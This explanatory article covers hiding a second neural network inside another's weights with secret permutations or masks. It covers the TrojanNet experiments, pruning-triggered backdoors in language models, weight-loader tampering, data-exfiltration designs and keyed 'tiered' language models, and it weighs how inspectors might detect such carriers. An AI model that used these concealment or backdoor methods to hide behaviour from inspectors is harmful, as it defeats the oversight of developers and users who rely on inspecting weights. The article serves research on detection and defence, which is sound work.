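# Hiding a second network inside a neural network's weights with secret permutations or masks

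## Two ways to hide a network in another network's weights

A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine what it computes. Someone training a network can arrange its weights so that it does an ordinary task as published, but a different task once a person who knows a secret reorders the weights or switches some of them off. The published network is the **carrier network**, and its ordinary task is the **public task**. The network that results from either change is the **hidden network**, and its task is the **secret task**. The **key** is the secret information that determines which weights to move or switch off.

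In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) hid networks inside image classifiers by reordering weights. Later researchers did something similar with language models, and also planted behaviour that appears when a user deletes weights to save memory.

### Why there is room

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as pixel values, and returns other numbers, such as a score for each possible label. Each of its layers multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. This is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers a measure of error called the loss. The weights stay fixed after training, and a published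 network is little more than a file of these weights and a description of the layers.

Many settings of a network's weights do the public task about equally well, and the more weights the network has beyond what the task requires, the more such settings there are. A sender can therefore look for a setting in which the same weights, rearranged, also do something else. Guo and colleagues call the surplus of weights "excess capacity" and point out that modern networks often have far more weights than training examples. ResNet50, the image classifier in their experiments, has about 25.6 million weights, while CIFAR-10, one of the image collections they used, has 50,000 training pictures.

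The argument does not apply as directly to language models, which usually train on many more tokens (word fragments) than they have weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, and found that they memorize their training data until this capacity is full. A small language model trained on enough text therefore has no obvious unused storage. Yet El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, trained language models on about 100 tokens per weight and still got two working networks from one set of weights, so full storage evidently does not rule out a second function. Their test was easier than the one on image classifiers, though, because the key moved only about 5% of the weights and both networks first trained on the same English text,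 so they could share most of what they needed.

### Permutations and masks

Write the weights of one layer as a list, w = (w₁, …, w_d). A **weight permutation** π reorders the list:

w → w_π = (w_π(1), …, w_π(d))

Every value survives, in a new place. A **mask** M is a list of d zeros and ones, and it acts by multiplication, entry by entry:

w → M⊙w = (M₁w₁, …, M_d w_d)

A one keeps the weight where it is and a zero switches it off.

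A layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights, which is enough to illustrate both methods. Let w = (2, −1, 1, 3), where the first two weights feed the first output and the last two feed the second. Suppose the outputs are scores for "cat" and "dog", and the input is (1, 1). The permutation moves the last weight to the front, and the mask is M = (1, 0, 1, 0).

| Arrangement | Weights | Cat score | Dog score |
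|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2, −1, 1, 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Permuted | 3, 2, −1, 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| Masked | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The published layer outputs "dog". Applying either the permutation or the mask changes the output to "cat" without introducing any new nonzero numbers. Four weights allow 24 orderings and 16 masks, and these counts grow quickly with the number of weights. Guo and colleagues put the number of orderings at about 10^152,336 for one convolutional layer of ResNet50, which has 36,864 weights.

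Nearly all of those orderings produce a network that performs badly. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped a randomly chosen 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, its score on the exam-style benchmark MMLU fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. A sender who picks the permutation first therefore has to train the weights to work in both orders. With masks, the sender can instead fix the weights first and search only over masks, as the method in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) does. The weights need not be trained either. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats it as settled that large random networks contain strong lottery tickets, which are subnetworks that perform well with no training of their weights.

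### Reorderings that change nothing

Some permutations leave a network's behaviour exactly as it was, and these hide nothing. Take a network with two layers, which computes W₂·ReLU(W₁·x), and let P be a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones that shuffles the neurons in the middle. Then

W₂·Pᵀ·ReLU(P·W₁·x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁·x)

ReLU acts on each number separately, so shuffling before it gives the same result as shuffling after it: ReLU(P·W₁·x) = P·ReLU(W₁·x). Pᵀ then undoes the shuffle, because Pᵀ·P is the identity.

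The four weights above can serve as W₁. For the input (1, 1), the middle neurons give 1 and 4, and if the next layer has weights (5, 1), the final output is 5·1 + 1·4 = 9. If we swap the two neurons, so that they give 4 and 1, and also swap the next layer's weights, the output is still 1·4 + 5·1 = 9. Swapping only the neurons would give 5·4 + 1·1 = 21. A **function-preserving permutation** reorders whole neurons (or, in a convolutional network, whole channels) consistently in every matrix that produces or uses their outputs, so the network's final output stays the same.

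*A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) traces the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) give the general form for any number of layers, in which each weight matrix W_ℓ becomes P_ℓ·W_ℓ·P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ and the order of the network's inputs and outputs stays fixed. Such relabellings are a tiny fraction of all reorderings. In the ResNet50 layer above, shuffling the 64 input channels and the 64 output channels gives about 10^178 of the 10^152,336 possible orderings. Shuffling the entries within a convolution's small grid of weights is not a relabelling, because it produces a different convolution (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026).

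Moving whole neurons does not guarantee the matching needed to preserve a network's function. The keys of El Feghali and colleagues swap complete neurons and attention heads (the parts of a language model that relate words to one another) between different layers. Each one then receives different inputs, so the function changes.

A supplier can ship the same network with its neurons in any order, so anyone who examines the weights has to account for reordering. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting tampered networks, recommends that weight-based detectors ignore neuron order, but reports that its own detectors of this type often performed worse than the leading ones.

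Two networks can also share one set of weights without either being hidden. Ito and colleagues relabel the neurons of one trained network so that it interferes as little as possible with another, then add the two sets of weights. Anybody who runs the merged network gets roughly the sum of both networks' scores. Hiding one of the networks requires a way to switch it on that the public does not have.

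### How this differs from a backdoor

A **backdoor** is planted misbehaviour with its switch in the input. The network works normally until it meets a **trigger**, such as a small sticker on a traffic sign, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, write the idea as a formula:

y = g(x)·h(x) + f(x)·(1 − h(x))

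Here f is the normal behaviour, g is the planted behaviour, and h is a recogniser that equals 1 when the input x carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. The weights of a backdoored network stay fixed, so x alone determines which behaviour runs. Running a hidden network instead requires changing the weights from w to the permuted weights w_π or the masked weights M⊙w, while x can stay the same. Trying every possible input would therefore eventually trigger a backdoor but would never run a network hidden in a carrier.

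The same divide exists with passwords. Some developers have trained language models to withhold an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A little further training on examples of the ability tends to restore it without the password, so El Feghali and colleagues moved the key into the weights.

The name "TrojanNet" has more than one meaning. Guo and colleagues use it for their hidden network. In the same year, Tang and colleagues gave it to an unrelated attack, which is an ordinary backdoor. They attach a network of 32 neurons to a finished classifier to detect a trigger pattern in a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. The attack leaves the classifier's own weights unchanged and uses no permutations or masks. Some of the detection literature also uses "TrojanNet" for any network with a backdoor, so a claim that a tool detects TrojanNets may have nothing to do with secret permutations.

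### Sender, receiver and inspector

Steganography is the old practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking medium, and Guo and colleagues take three roles from it. The **sender** trains the carrier network with the hidden network in it and publishes the result. The **receiver** obtains the carrier and uses the key to extract the hidden network. The **inspector** tries to find out whether the carrier contains a hidden network. Steganography has to conceal that a message exists, while encryption only has to keep it unreadable. The sender has therefore failed as soon as the inspector can tell the carrier from an ordinary network, even if the inspector never recovers the hidden one.

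This inspector knows all the weights, both tasks, and the procedures for embedding and extraction, but not the key. The assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) states for steganography: a scheme should remain secure when the adversary knows every detail of it except the key. The paper also criticizes a popular family of schemes, which use neural networks to hide pictures inside other pictures, because most of them have no key and anyone who knows the algorithm could extract the hidden picture.

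Guo and colleagues use the principle to dismiss an easy alternative, compressing the secret network and writing it into the last binary digits of the carrier's weights. They argue that an inspector who knows the trick can simply read the digits. This argument is slightly hasty, because a sender could encrypt the compressed network first. The encrypted digits would resemble noise, as the last digits of trained weights already do.

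Assuming that the inspector knows the secret task can be realistic, because the inspector might be a company's own security team, which knows what it is guarding. The assumption also rules out the simplest form of hiding, where the sender trains one network on both tasks in the normal way and doesn't disclose one of them. An inspector with test data for the secret task would run the network on it and see good results. The same test on a carrier should not produce good results, because the carrier does not do the secret task in its published order.

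Guo and colleagues use a short seed as the key instead of a full list of positions, which for a permutation is at least as long as the list of weights. A pseudo-random generator, a fixed procedure whose output looks random, expands the seed into a permutation for each layer, so the sender and receiver need to share only a few hundred bits or a password that a person can remember. Without a key, the weights stay in their published order. Masks can work the same way. In *Unified Steganography via Implicit Neural Representation* (2025), a number agreed beforehand determines which weight positions hold the hidden data. This works only if the sender fixes the positions before training, because a mask found by search isn't generated from a seed.

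### How the hidden network gets switched on

In the simplest case, the receiver rearranges the weights on their own machine. Guo and colleagues imagine an industrial spy who trains a company's proprietary model into a network the company plans to release publicly. An accomplice outside the company then downloads the release and applies the key. El Feghali and colleagues use the same mechanism openly. Their release would announce that a second configuration exists, and authorised users would get the key, so their concern is whether an outsider can reach the second network.

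The rearranging could also happen on a victim's machine. An attacker who had tampered with the software that loads the weights from disk could make it permute them as it loads them. The file on disk would still match the published one byte for byte. The victim would hardly notice a delay, because El Feghali and colleagues needed under 4 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100 processor to apply their partial permutations to models of up to a billion weights, and about 41 milliseconds for 30 billion. But an attacker who already controls code on the machine could instead fetch a separate malicious network. Hiding the network only avoids a suspicious extra file, and it requires the tampered code to contain the key, or some means of getting it, which an inspector of the whole machine might find.

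A user can also apply the mask unwittingly, by pruning the network. **Pruning** means setting a share of a network's weights to zero to save memory or time, and the choice of which weights go to zero is a mask. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes language models that look harmless until a user prunes them with any of three algorithms. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports image classifiers with backdoors that switch on after pruning or, in other cases, after quantization (rounding the weights to fewer digits). The attacker needs no accomplice or tampered software, but the method also has no key. The pruning algorithms are public, so an inspector who thinks to prune the model can run them and test the result. By Kerckhoffs's standard, such a model is not hidden.

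### From trojan horse to steganography

The founding paper's account of the danger changed between versions. The early version, by Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), was titled *TrojanNet: Exposing the Danger of Trojan Horse Attack on Neural Networks*. Its abstract begins with the opacity of large networks, which lets adversaries hide a malicious network inside a benign "transport network". By the May 2021 revision, the title was *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, and the abstract began with excess capacity instead. The malicious network was now called a secret network and the transport network a carrier, although the old term still appears in a figure caption. In both abstracts, the authors claim to prove that detection is computationally infeasible.

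The later framing, the spy story, suits the method better. A permutation is useful to whoever holds the key, and in the spy story that person also runs the hidden network. In the trojan horse framing, the victim runs it, so the attacker must also give the victim the key and the code that rearranges the weights.

For steganography, a trained network is also a less conspicuous place to hide another network than a more traditional carrier such as images. Guo and colleagues calculate that hiding ResNet50's weights, at 32 bits each, would take about 4 billion pixels at the rate of HiDDeN, a neural method for hiding data in images. Sharing that many images would attract attention, but releasing another trained network would not. The revised paper also suggests a legitimate use, in which someone proves they own a network by producing the key to something hidden in it.

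## Experiments with secret permutations in image classifiers

Guo and colleagues make a carrier network by training the public and secret tasks together on one list of weights, which every training step uses in two different orders. They trained ResNet50 this way on pairs of small image datasets, and then on four datasets at once. In most cases each network performed nearly as well as one that did not share its weights. No one seems to have published a replication of these experiments, although the code is public and later researchers have got related designs to work.

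Early work on storing several networks in one set of weights aimed to prevent forgetting, not to hide a network. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) wanted a network to learn a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. They gave each task a "context", a fixed matrix that transforms the weights before the network uses them. Random permutation matrices were one option, though most of their tests used random sign flips. They trained a network on fifty versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. It averaged 97.6% accuracy on the last ten versions, compared with 61.8% for an ordinary network. Later researchers extended the method to Transformers, the design behind most language models. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) notes that such methods still need a context, a mask or some other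 selector to retrieve the right network. A TrojanNet, the hidden network designed by Guo and colleagues, uses a secret selector.

### Two losses on one list of weights

Each training step takes one batch of labelled pictures for the public task and another for the secret task. The public batch goes through the network with the weights w in their published order, and the secret batch goes through with the weights in the permuted order w_π. The total loss is the sum of the two errors:

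L(w) = L_public(w) + L_secret(w_π)

A sender who cares more about one task can multiply its term by a constant.

Training then needs the gradient, which is the list of slopes that show how much the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. The slopes of the secret loss come out in the permuted order, because the calculation treats w_π as the network's weights. Entry j of w_π is the weight w_π(j), so slope j belongs to that weight, and the inverse permutation π⁻¹ returns every slope to its owner:

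∂L/∂w = ∂L_public/∂w + (∂L_secret/∂w_π)_π⁻¹

This example reuses the four weights from earlier, (2, −1, 1, 3), with the permutation that moves the last weight to the front. The losses have the hypothetical slopes below, and training subtracts a tenth of the summed slope from each weight.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, published order | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Public slopes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
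| Secret slopes, permuted order | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Secret slopes, carried back | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Sum of public and carried-back slopes | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| New weights | 1.97 | −1 | 0.99 | 2.97 |

The fourth weight comes first in the permuted order, so it receives the first secret slope, 0.4. Increasing this weight would lower the public loss but raise the secret loss. The secret slope is steeper, so the weight shrinks to 2.97. For the second weight, the two slopes cancel, and it stays at −1. Over thousands of steps, updates that combine both slopes can lead to weights that work in both orders.

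Multi-task learning, the usual way to train one network on several tasks, also adds up the losses, but its tasks share features. The early layers might learn to detect edges and textures, which every task then uses. The networks in a TrojanNet share only weight values, and a weight that helps the carrier detect an edge may connect two unrelated neurons in the hidden network, so neither task can build on what the other has learned. If the permutation left every weight in place, the method would become multi-task learning, so Guo and colleagues want permutations that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

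The paper compares the effect of the secret updates on the public task to harmless random noise. This intuition is unproven, but the size of the layers makes it plausible. In a layer of 36,864 weights, a random shuffle leaves the two tasks' gradients with a typical correlation of about 1/√36,864, or 0.005. The secret task's updates are therefore almost random relative to the public task, at least early in training, before the weights have adapted to the permutation.

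### From a password to a permutation for each layer

A pseudo-random generator guarantees random-looking permutations only if its key is drawn at random. A memorable password is not random, and two similar passwords might give related permutations. Guo and colleagues propose first passing the key through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of fixed length. Even a slight change in the input produces a completely different string.

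Each layer also needs its own permutation. ResNet50 has many layers of the same shape, and using a single key directly would shuffle them all identically, so the carrier and the hidden network would share weights in the same pattern in each one. To avoid this, layer 1 uses the key k, layer 2 uses F(k), layer 3 uses F(F(k)), and so on. F can be as simple as adding a constant, because the hash function turns even similar keys into unrelated permutations.

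The permutation rearranges weights only within each layer, so each layer of the hidden network contains exactly the same values as the corresponding layer of the carrier, and the two networks have the same architecture.

In their experiments, Guo and colleagues generated the permutations with PyTorch's standard random-number functions, which are not designed to withstand cryptographic attacks. This does not affect the accuracy figures, but a sender who relied on the key's secrecy would need a cryptographically secure generator.

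### Why stored averages would give the hidden network away

ResNet50 normally uses batch normalization, which rescales the output of each channel to a standard mean and spread. During training it computes the mean and variance from the current batch of pictures. It also keeps running averages of them, which the finished network uses to classify a single picture. These averages are part of the published file.

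Permuting the weights changes what every channel computes, so the hidden network can't use the carrier's normalization means and variances and needs its own set. If the sender ships both sets, an inspector can detect the second one by opening the file and counting them. The receiver could keep the second set privately, but ResNet50 normalizes 26,560 channels, and a mean and a variance for each would add about 53,000 numbers to the key, too many to memorize. The receiver could also recompute the means and variances from batches of new pictures, but Guo and colleagues note that this is inaccurate for small batches and impossible when pictures arrive one at a time.

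Their solution is group normalization, which divides the channels into groups and computes each group's mean and variance from the current image alone, so the network doesn't need to store averages. Layer normalization, which most language models use or adapt, avoids the problem in the same way.

The early version of the paper used batch normalization in all its experiments, with a separate set of parameters for each key. These results are good evidence that the weights can hold more than one network, but even the simplest inspection of the carrier network would find the extra parameters. The 2021 revision added tests with group normalization, which give a better estimate of how much concealment reduces performance.

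### Accuracy with two and four tasks

Guo and colleagues used four labelled image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object, SVHN contains digits from house numbers, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. They trained ResNet50 on each dataset alone, on all six pairs, and on all four datasets at once with four permutations. They ran every setting five times. The figures below are mean test accuracies in percent, and the rows for pairs give the range over the three partners.

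| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, alone | 94.45 | 75.14 | 97.94 | 97.61 |
| Batch normalization, in pairs | 94.00–94.36 | 75.15–75.46 | 97.74–98.00 | 97.25–97.41 |
| Batch normalization, all four | 93.83 | 74.89 | 97.73 | 97.52 |
| Group normalization, alone | 93.35 | 68.22 | 97.87 | 97.83 |
| Group normalization, in pairs | 92.48–93.09 | 68.82–69.57 | 96.95–97.45 | 97.54–97.78 |
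| Group normalization, all four | 90.04 | 65.81 | 96.75 | 97.11 |

With batch normalization, adding a second network barely reduces accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 94.45% alone to 94.33% when paired with CIFAR-100, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 is very slightly higher when paired than alone. With four networks in one set of weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still 93.83%.

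The carriers with group normalization lose more accuracy. In the same pairing, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls slightly, from 93.35% to 92.84%. With all four tasks it falls to 90.04%, so the network makes about 50% more mistakes than it does alone, and the five runs vary more.

ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100 alone loses almost seven points of accuracy when group normalization replaces batch normalization, far more than it loses by sharing its weights with another network. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two kinds of normalization performed about equally well, but their own CIFAR-100 results don't match it. A sender who wanted a competitive public classifier would notice the difference, and so might an inspector who wondered why the sender had chosen the weaker option.

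Guo and colleagues also tested whether the two tasks could be of different kinds. The network had to read an SVHN digit by outputting a single number rather than choosing among ten labels, with the squared difference from the right answer as its loss. Trained alone on this task, it got 95.82% of digits right. When the task was paired with ordinary classification on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, it got 95.68%, 95.47% and 94.04% right, respectively. Guo and colleagues call the effect negligible, which is fair for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but a little generous for GTSRB. Accuracy on all three classification tasks was slightly higher than when they were trained alone. These runs used batch normalization.

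The carrier in these experiments had plenty of spare capacity, which is the best case for hiding another network inside it. The CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and ResNet50 was designed for ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand kinds of object. The experiments don't show how much performance a carrier would lose if its public task already used most of its capacity.

### Ten networks in one, and how independent they are

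To find out how many networks fit, Guo and colleagues trained ResNet50 with up to ten keys. This time, all the keys led to networks for the same task, either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. With ten keys, the networks' average accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points on CIFAR-100. Ten separate copies of ResNet50 would have needed ten times as many weights.

This is the most striking number in the paper, but it doesn't show that a releasable carrier can hide ten networks. The early version already mentioned the ten-key test and used batch normalization throughout, so each of the ten networks probably had its own stored averages. Ten networks for one task may also be easier to fit than ten for different tasks.

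The result would be much less interesting if the ten networks were near-copies of one another. Guo and colleagues tested for this by combining them into an ensemble, which averages their predictions. An ensemble beats its members only to the extent that they make different mistakes, so the size of the gain indirectly measures how independent they are.

The experiments compared the permuted networks with ensembles of separately trained ResNet50 networks, each with a full set of weights, and with ensembles of HashedNets. A HashedNet is a compressed network in which a hash function assigns many weight positions to the same stored value. When K permuted networks share one set of weights, each has on average 1/K of the weights to itself, so the fair comparison is with HashedNets compressed to 1/K of their size.

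The individual permuted networks were about as accurate as the HashedNets for every K from 1 to 10. Voting improved their accuracy about as much as it did for either of the other ensembles. With two or three keys, the ensemble of permuted networks did about as well as the ensemble of separate ResNet50s, without extra weights. With five or ten keys it fell behind, because its individual networks had become less accurate.

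Sharing weights through random permutations therefore seems to reduce a network's capacity but have little other effect. The permuted networks' mistakes differ from one another as much as those of networks that share no weights. This is good evidence that the carrier and the hidden network work independently, but it doesn't show that the carrier's weights look ordinary. Training the same weights in ten different arrangements could leave a statistical peculiarity in them even if the ten networks make unrelated mistakes.

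If this account is right, networks with less spare capacity should lose more accuracy. ResNet18, which has about 11.7 million weights, did lose more than the larger ResNet50 for every number of keys. This is weak evidence of a trend, since it compares only two networks, which differ in depth as well as size. But Cheung and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different method when they varied the width of a simple network from 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer. At the largest width, accuracy on the first task hardly changed after the network was trained on 49 others.

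### What the sender has to control

Applying a random key to a trained network ruins it, so the sender has to train the carrier from scratch with the data for both tasks. El Feghali and colleagues face the same limit with their language models. Each training step also runs two networks instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Deep Network Steganography*, avoid joint training by starting with a finished secret network and inserting additional filters (small grids of weights) into its convolutional layers. They then train only the additional filters until the enlarged network does the public task. The original weights never change, so a receiver whose key identifies which filters to remove recovers the secret network exactly. The drawback is that the public network must be larger than the secret one. During training,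 they also push the mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights towards those of an ordinary network. They reason that trained weights tend to follow a bell curve, which these two numbers fully describe. An inspector could still measure other properties, such as how the filters relate to one another.

Guo and colleagues' carrier must also have at least as many outputs as the hidden network, because a permutation can't supply missing outputs. If the secret task has fewer labels than the public one, the hidden network can use just the first few outputs. This requirement qualifies their remark that the public and secret tasks are interchangeable because both enter the total loss in the same way. A network that hides CIFAR-100 behind CIFAR-10 would need a hundred outputs for a public task with ten labels, and the ninety unused outputs would look suspicious, so CIFAR-100 has to be the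 public task in a covert release.

The experiments did not include an inspector who knew the method and tried to defeat it. Guo and colleagues show that the carrier performs its public task normally, and they report that without the key it does no better than a random network on the secret task. Beyond these results, they rely on a proof that one version of the inspector's search problem is NP-complete. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so the proof does not show that the search is hard for these particular carriers. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls the attack "tough to detect", but it is a review of other people's work, not an independent test.

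### Later designs

Several groups have since trained networks that share weights with a hidden one, mostly to show how an insider could secretly extract private data. Their work supports the central claim that one set of weights can serve two purposes, although none of these studies is a replication.

In the 2022 conference paper *House of Cans*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues remove the requirement that both networks have the same layers. They fill the carrier and the hidden networks from a single pool of weights, reusing it as often as necessary, so the networks can have any shape. The hidden networks memorize private data and reproduce it on demand. In one experiment, they hid more than 1,000 face photographs in a ResNet18 carrier trained on CIFAR-10, and the carrier lost less than 1% of its accuracy. The recovered photographs closely resembled the originals. Writing the photographs directly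 into the last 16 bits of each weight would have stored about 38.

The related *Matryoshka* (2022) reports hiding eight networks in one carrier, or a single network 26 times the carrier's size. The larger network can fit because it fills its layers by repeating a small pool of weights, so it has far fewer independent weights than weight positions.

*Matryoshka* also reports in its abstract that inspectors with various amounts of prior knowledge could hardly tell a carrier from a normal network. This may not hold for pooled weights in general. Pan and colleagues make the pool smaller than the carrier so that the receiver can use one copy of a weight to repair another. The published file therefore contains many exact repeats, which ordinary training almost never produces. Unless the sender alters the copies afterwards, an inspector could find them by sorting the weights.

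A rearrangement doesn't have to be random. In *Transpose Attack*, Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023) trained networks that classify pictures when run forwards and reproduce memorized pictures when run backwards, with the layers in reverse order and each weight matrix transposed. A three-layer network memorized all 60,000 training pictures of the MNIST handwritten digits. A new classifier trained on 30,000 recovered digits scored 98.19%, against 98.44% for one trained on the originals. The results were weaker on the harder CIFAR-10 pictures, where a classifier trained on 4,096 recovered pictures scored 61.19%, against 78.53% for one trained on the originals.

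This attack has no key because every network is reversed in the same way, so an inspector who knows about the attack can run a suspect network backwards. Amit and colleagues propose a detector that searches for an input that makes the reversed network produce something like a picture from the private collection, and treats success as a sign of tampering. The same search would not work against a TrojanNet unless the inspector could first guess the permutation.

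*Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) applies weight sharing to federated learning, in which several organisations train a common model without pooling their data. Each participant sends a model to a central server. In this attack, some of the model's weights, spread evenly over the layers, also form a second network that has memorized the participant's data. A malicious server reassembles this second network.

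### Hidden networks as proof of ownership

Guo and colleagues did not test their suggestion that a hidden network could serve as proof of ownership, but others have built similar watermarks. *HufuNet* (2021) splits a small second network into two pieces and embeds one in the protected network, at positions that depend on a secret key. The owner keeps the other piece and joins the two to prove ownership. *OVLA* (2023) is closer to a TrojanNet, because its watermark stays inactive until the owner adds a secret list of numbers δ to the weights. The network then computes f(x; θ+δ) instead of f(x; θ), where θ denotes the published weights. Training penalizes any response to the watermark without δ, which makes it harder for a thief to discover the watermark by trying inputs.

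Such a proof is convincing with permutations only if the key is short. Guo and colleagues found that they could rearrange the weights of a network with nothing hidden in it so that it did a second task well. A false claimant allowed to present any permutation could do the same to somebody else's network and call the result a watermark. This is much harder with a password of a few words, especially if the owner registered it before publishing the network.

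## Experiments with secret permutations in language models

In June 2026, El Feghali and colleagues applied permutation keys to language models, for a purpose that doesn't require the hidden network itself to be secret. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets every ability stored in them. A developer who wants to reserve some abilities for vetted users, such as advanced virology, must either train them out of the published version or keep the weights private and offer the model only as a monitored service. As an alternative, they propose the Tiered Language Model (TLM), a single published file that works as an ordinary model (the carrier) for everyone and as a more capable one (the hidden network) for people with the key.

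### What the key moves

The key is a list of swaps, each exchanging two neurons or two attention heads from different layers. A neuron moves with all its incoming and outgoing weights, and a head moves with its share of the layer's four attention matrices. Repeating a swap reverses it, so applying the key a second time restores the carrier exactly.

The moved units contain about 5% of the weights. El Feghali and colleagues list 2,742 swaps of neurons and only 5 of attention heads for the larger of their two main models, which has 650 million weights. These swaps are a much milder change than a TrojanNet's permutation, which scatters single weights across a whole layer.

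A developer can't add a key to a finished model without damaging it, and further training only partly repairs the damage. El Feghali and colleagues tested this with two English models of 180 million weights, one ordinary and one trained from the start to work in both arrangements of its weights. They applied a key to each and trained the moved weights on 2 billion tokens of Spanish, measuring the models' loss on English text along the way. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With the key applied, the ordinary model's English loss started above 5.0, equivalent to choosing among about 150 equally likely tokens. The model prepared for the key had reached 3.13 in pretraining, equivalent to about 23 tokens. The ordinary model improved during the Spanish training but never caught up with the prepared one.

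### Training in two stages

The first stage is joint pretraining, in which both networks learn to predict ordinary English web text. There is no secret data yet. Let S be the movable weights and R the rest. The two groups learn from different errors:

gradient for S = ∇L_hidden

gradient for R = ½∇L_carrier + ½∇L_hidden

Guo and colleagues let both tasks adjust every weight. Here, the carrier uses the weights in S whenever it runs, but its training updates only R. It therefore learns to depend less on S, so later changes to S should disrupt it less.

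In the second stage, private fine-tuning, the developer freezes R and trains only S on the secret task, with the weights in the keyed arrangement. The carrier contains the same weights, so its behaviour could still drift. To prevent this, El Feghali and colleagues add a penalty:

L(S) = L_secret + β·KL(p_before ‖ p_now)

The KL divergence measures how far the carrier's predictions on English text have moved from those it made before this stage. For a single prediction, it is the sum of p_before·ln(p_before/p_now) over all possible next tokens. Suppose the carrier used to give "mat" and "rug" a probability of 50% each. If it now gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. If it gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. A shift four times as large makes the divergence 25 times as large, so the penalty allows small changes but strongly discourages large ones. The main experiments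 used β = 0.1. With a smaller β, the hidden network learned more Spanish, but the model drifted further from its earlier behaviour on English.

The penalty covers only English text, so the training doesn't directly stop the carrier from getting better at Spanish. The experiments had to test whether it did.

Computing the penalty requires keeping a frozen copy of the earlier model in memory. El Feghali and colleagues also tried a version without the copy, training both networks on some English text alongside the secret task. The hidden network learned Spanish better this way, but the carrier's English got slightly worse. When one model had several keys, this version less reliably preserved what the earlier keys unlocked.

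### Spanish, instructions and invented people

El Feghali and colleagues pretrained the 180-million-weight model on 18 billion tokens and the 650-million-weight model on 65 billion. Models this small don't have dangerous abilities worth protecting, so the experiments used three harmless secret tasks.

The first was Spanish, for which they fine-tuned the larger model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish text. The hidden network's Spanish loss fell steadily while its English loss stayed about the same. The carrier did not improve in Spanish or get worse in English. The results for Portuguese were much the same. One example shows that the hidden network had clearly learned some Spanish. Given the prompt "La capital de España es" ("The capital of Spain is"), it didn't name the capital but continued in Spanish with "one of the cities of the province of Madrid", while the carrier repeated the prompt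 and the word "español".

The second task was following instructions, which a model trained only to continue text does badly. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, the hidden network won more than 85% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where another language model picks the better of two answers. The carrier won about 15%. The hidden network's rate started near 50%, and the two final rates add up to about 100%, which suggests that the judging model compared the two networks' answers with each other. If so, the result shows that the key makes a large difference, but not that the hidden network follows instructions well compared with other models.

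The third task, memorizing facts, gives the clearest measure of leakage. El Feghali and colleagues invented 400 people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. They wrote the four statements about each person in all 24 possible orders and fine-tuned the smaller model on the resulting 9,600 short biographies. To test recall, they gave the model three of the statements and asked it to complete the fourth. The hidden network got every answer right and the carrier got none. The paper describes this as recall of "all 400 facts", but 400 people with four attributes each make 1,600 facts.

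### The cost of a second network

Like a TrojanNet, the main models took about twice the usual computation to pretrain, because both networks ran at every step. El Feghali and colleagues also trained versions of the 180-million-weight model in which the hidden network ran less often. When it ran only every twentieth step, pretraining took about 5% more computation than usual, and the hidden network's English was almost as good as when it ran at every step. After fine-tuning on Spanish, the difference in Spanish loss nearly disappeared.

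The carrier also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same English loss, because 5% of its weights aren't adjusted to reduce its errors. If both overheads apply, a TLM takes about 11% more computation than an ordinary model of the same quality. The hidden network's final Spanish loss was similar to that of an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same text.

These drawbacks are modest, but no one has measured them on a model with more than 650 million weights. Larger keys gave the hidden network more capacity to learn Spanish, but left both networks slightly worse at English after pretraining.

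### Three keys in one model

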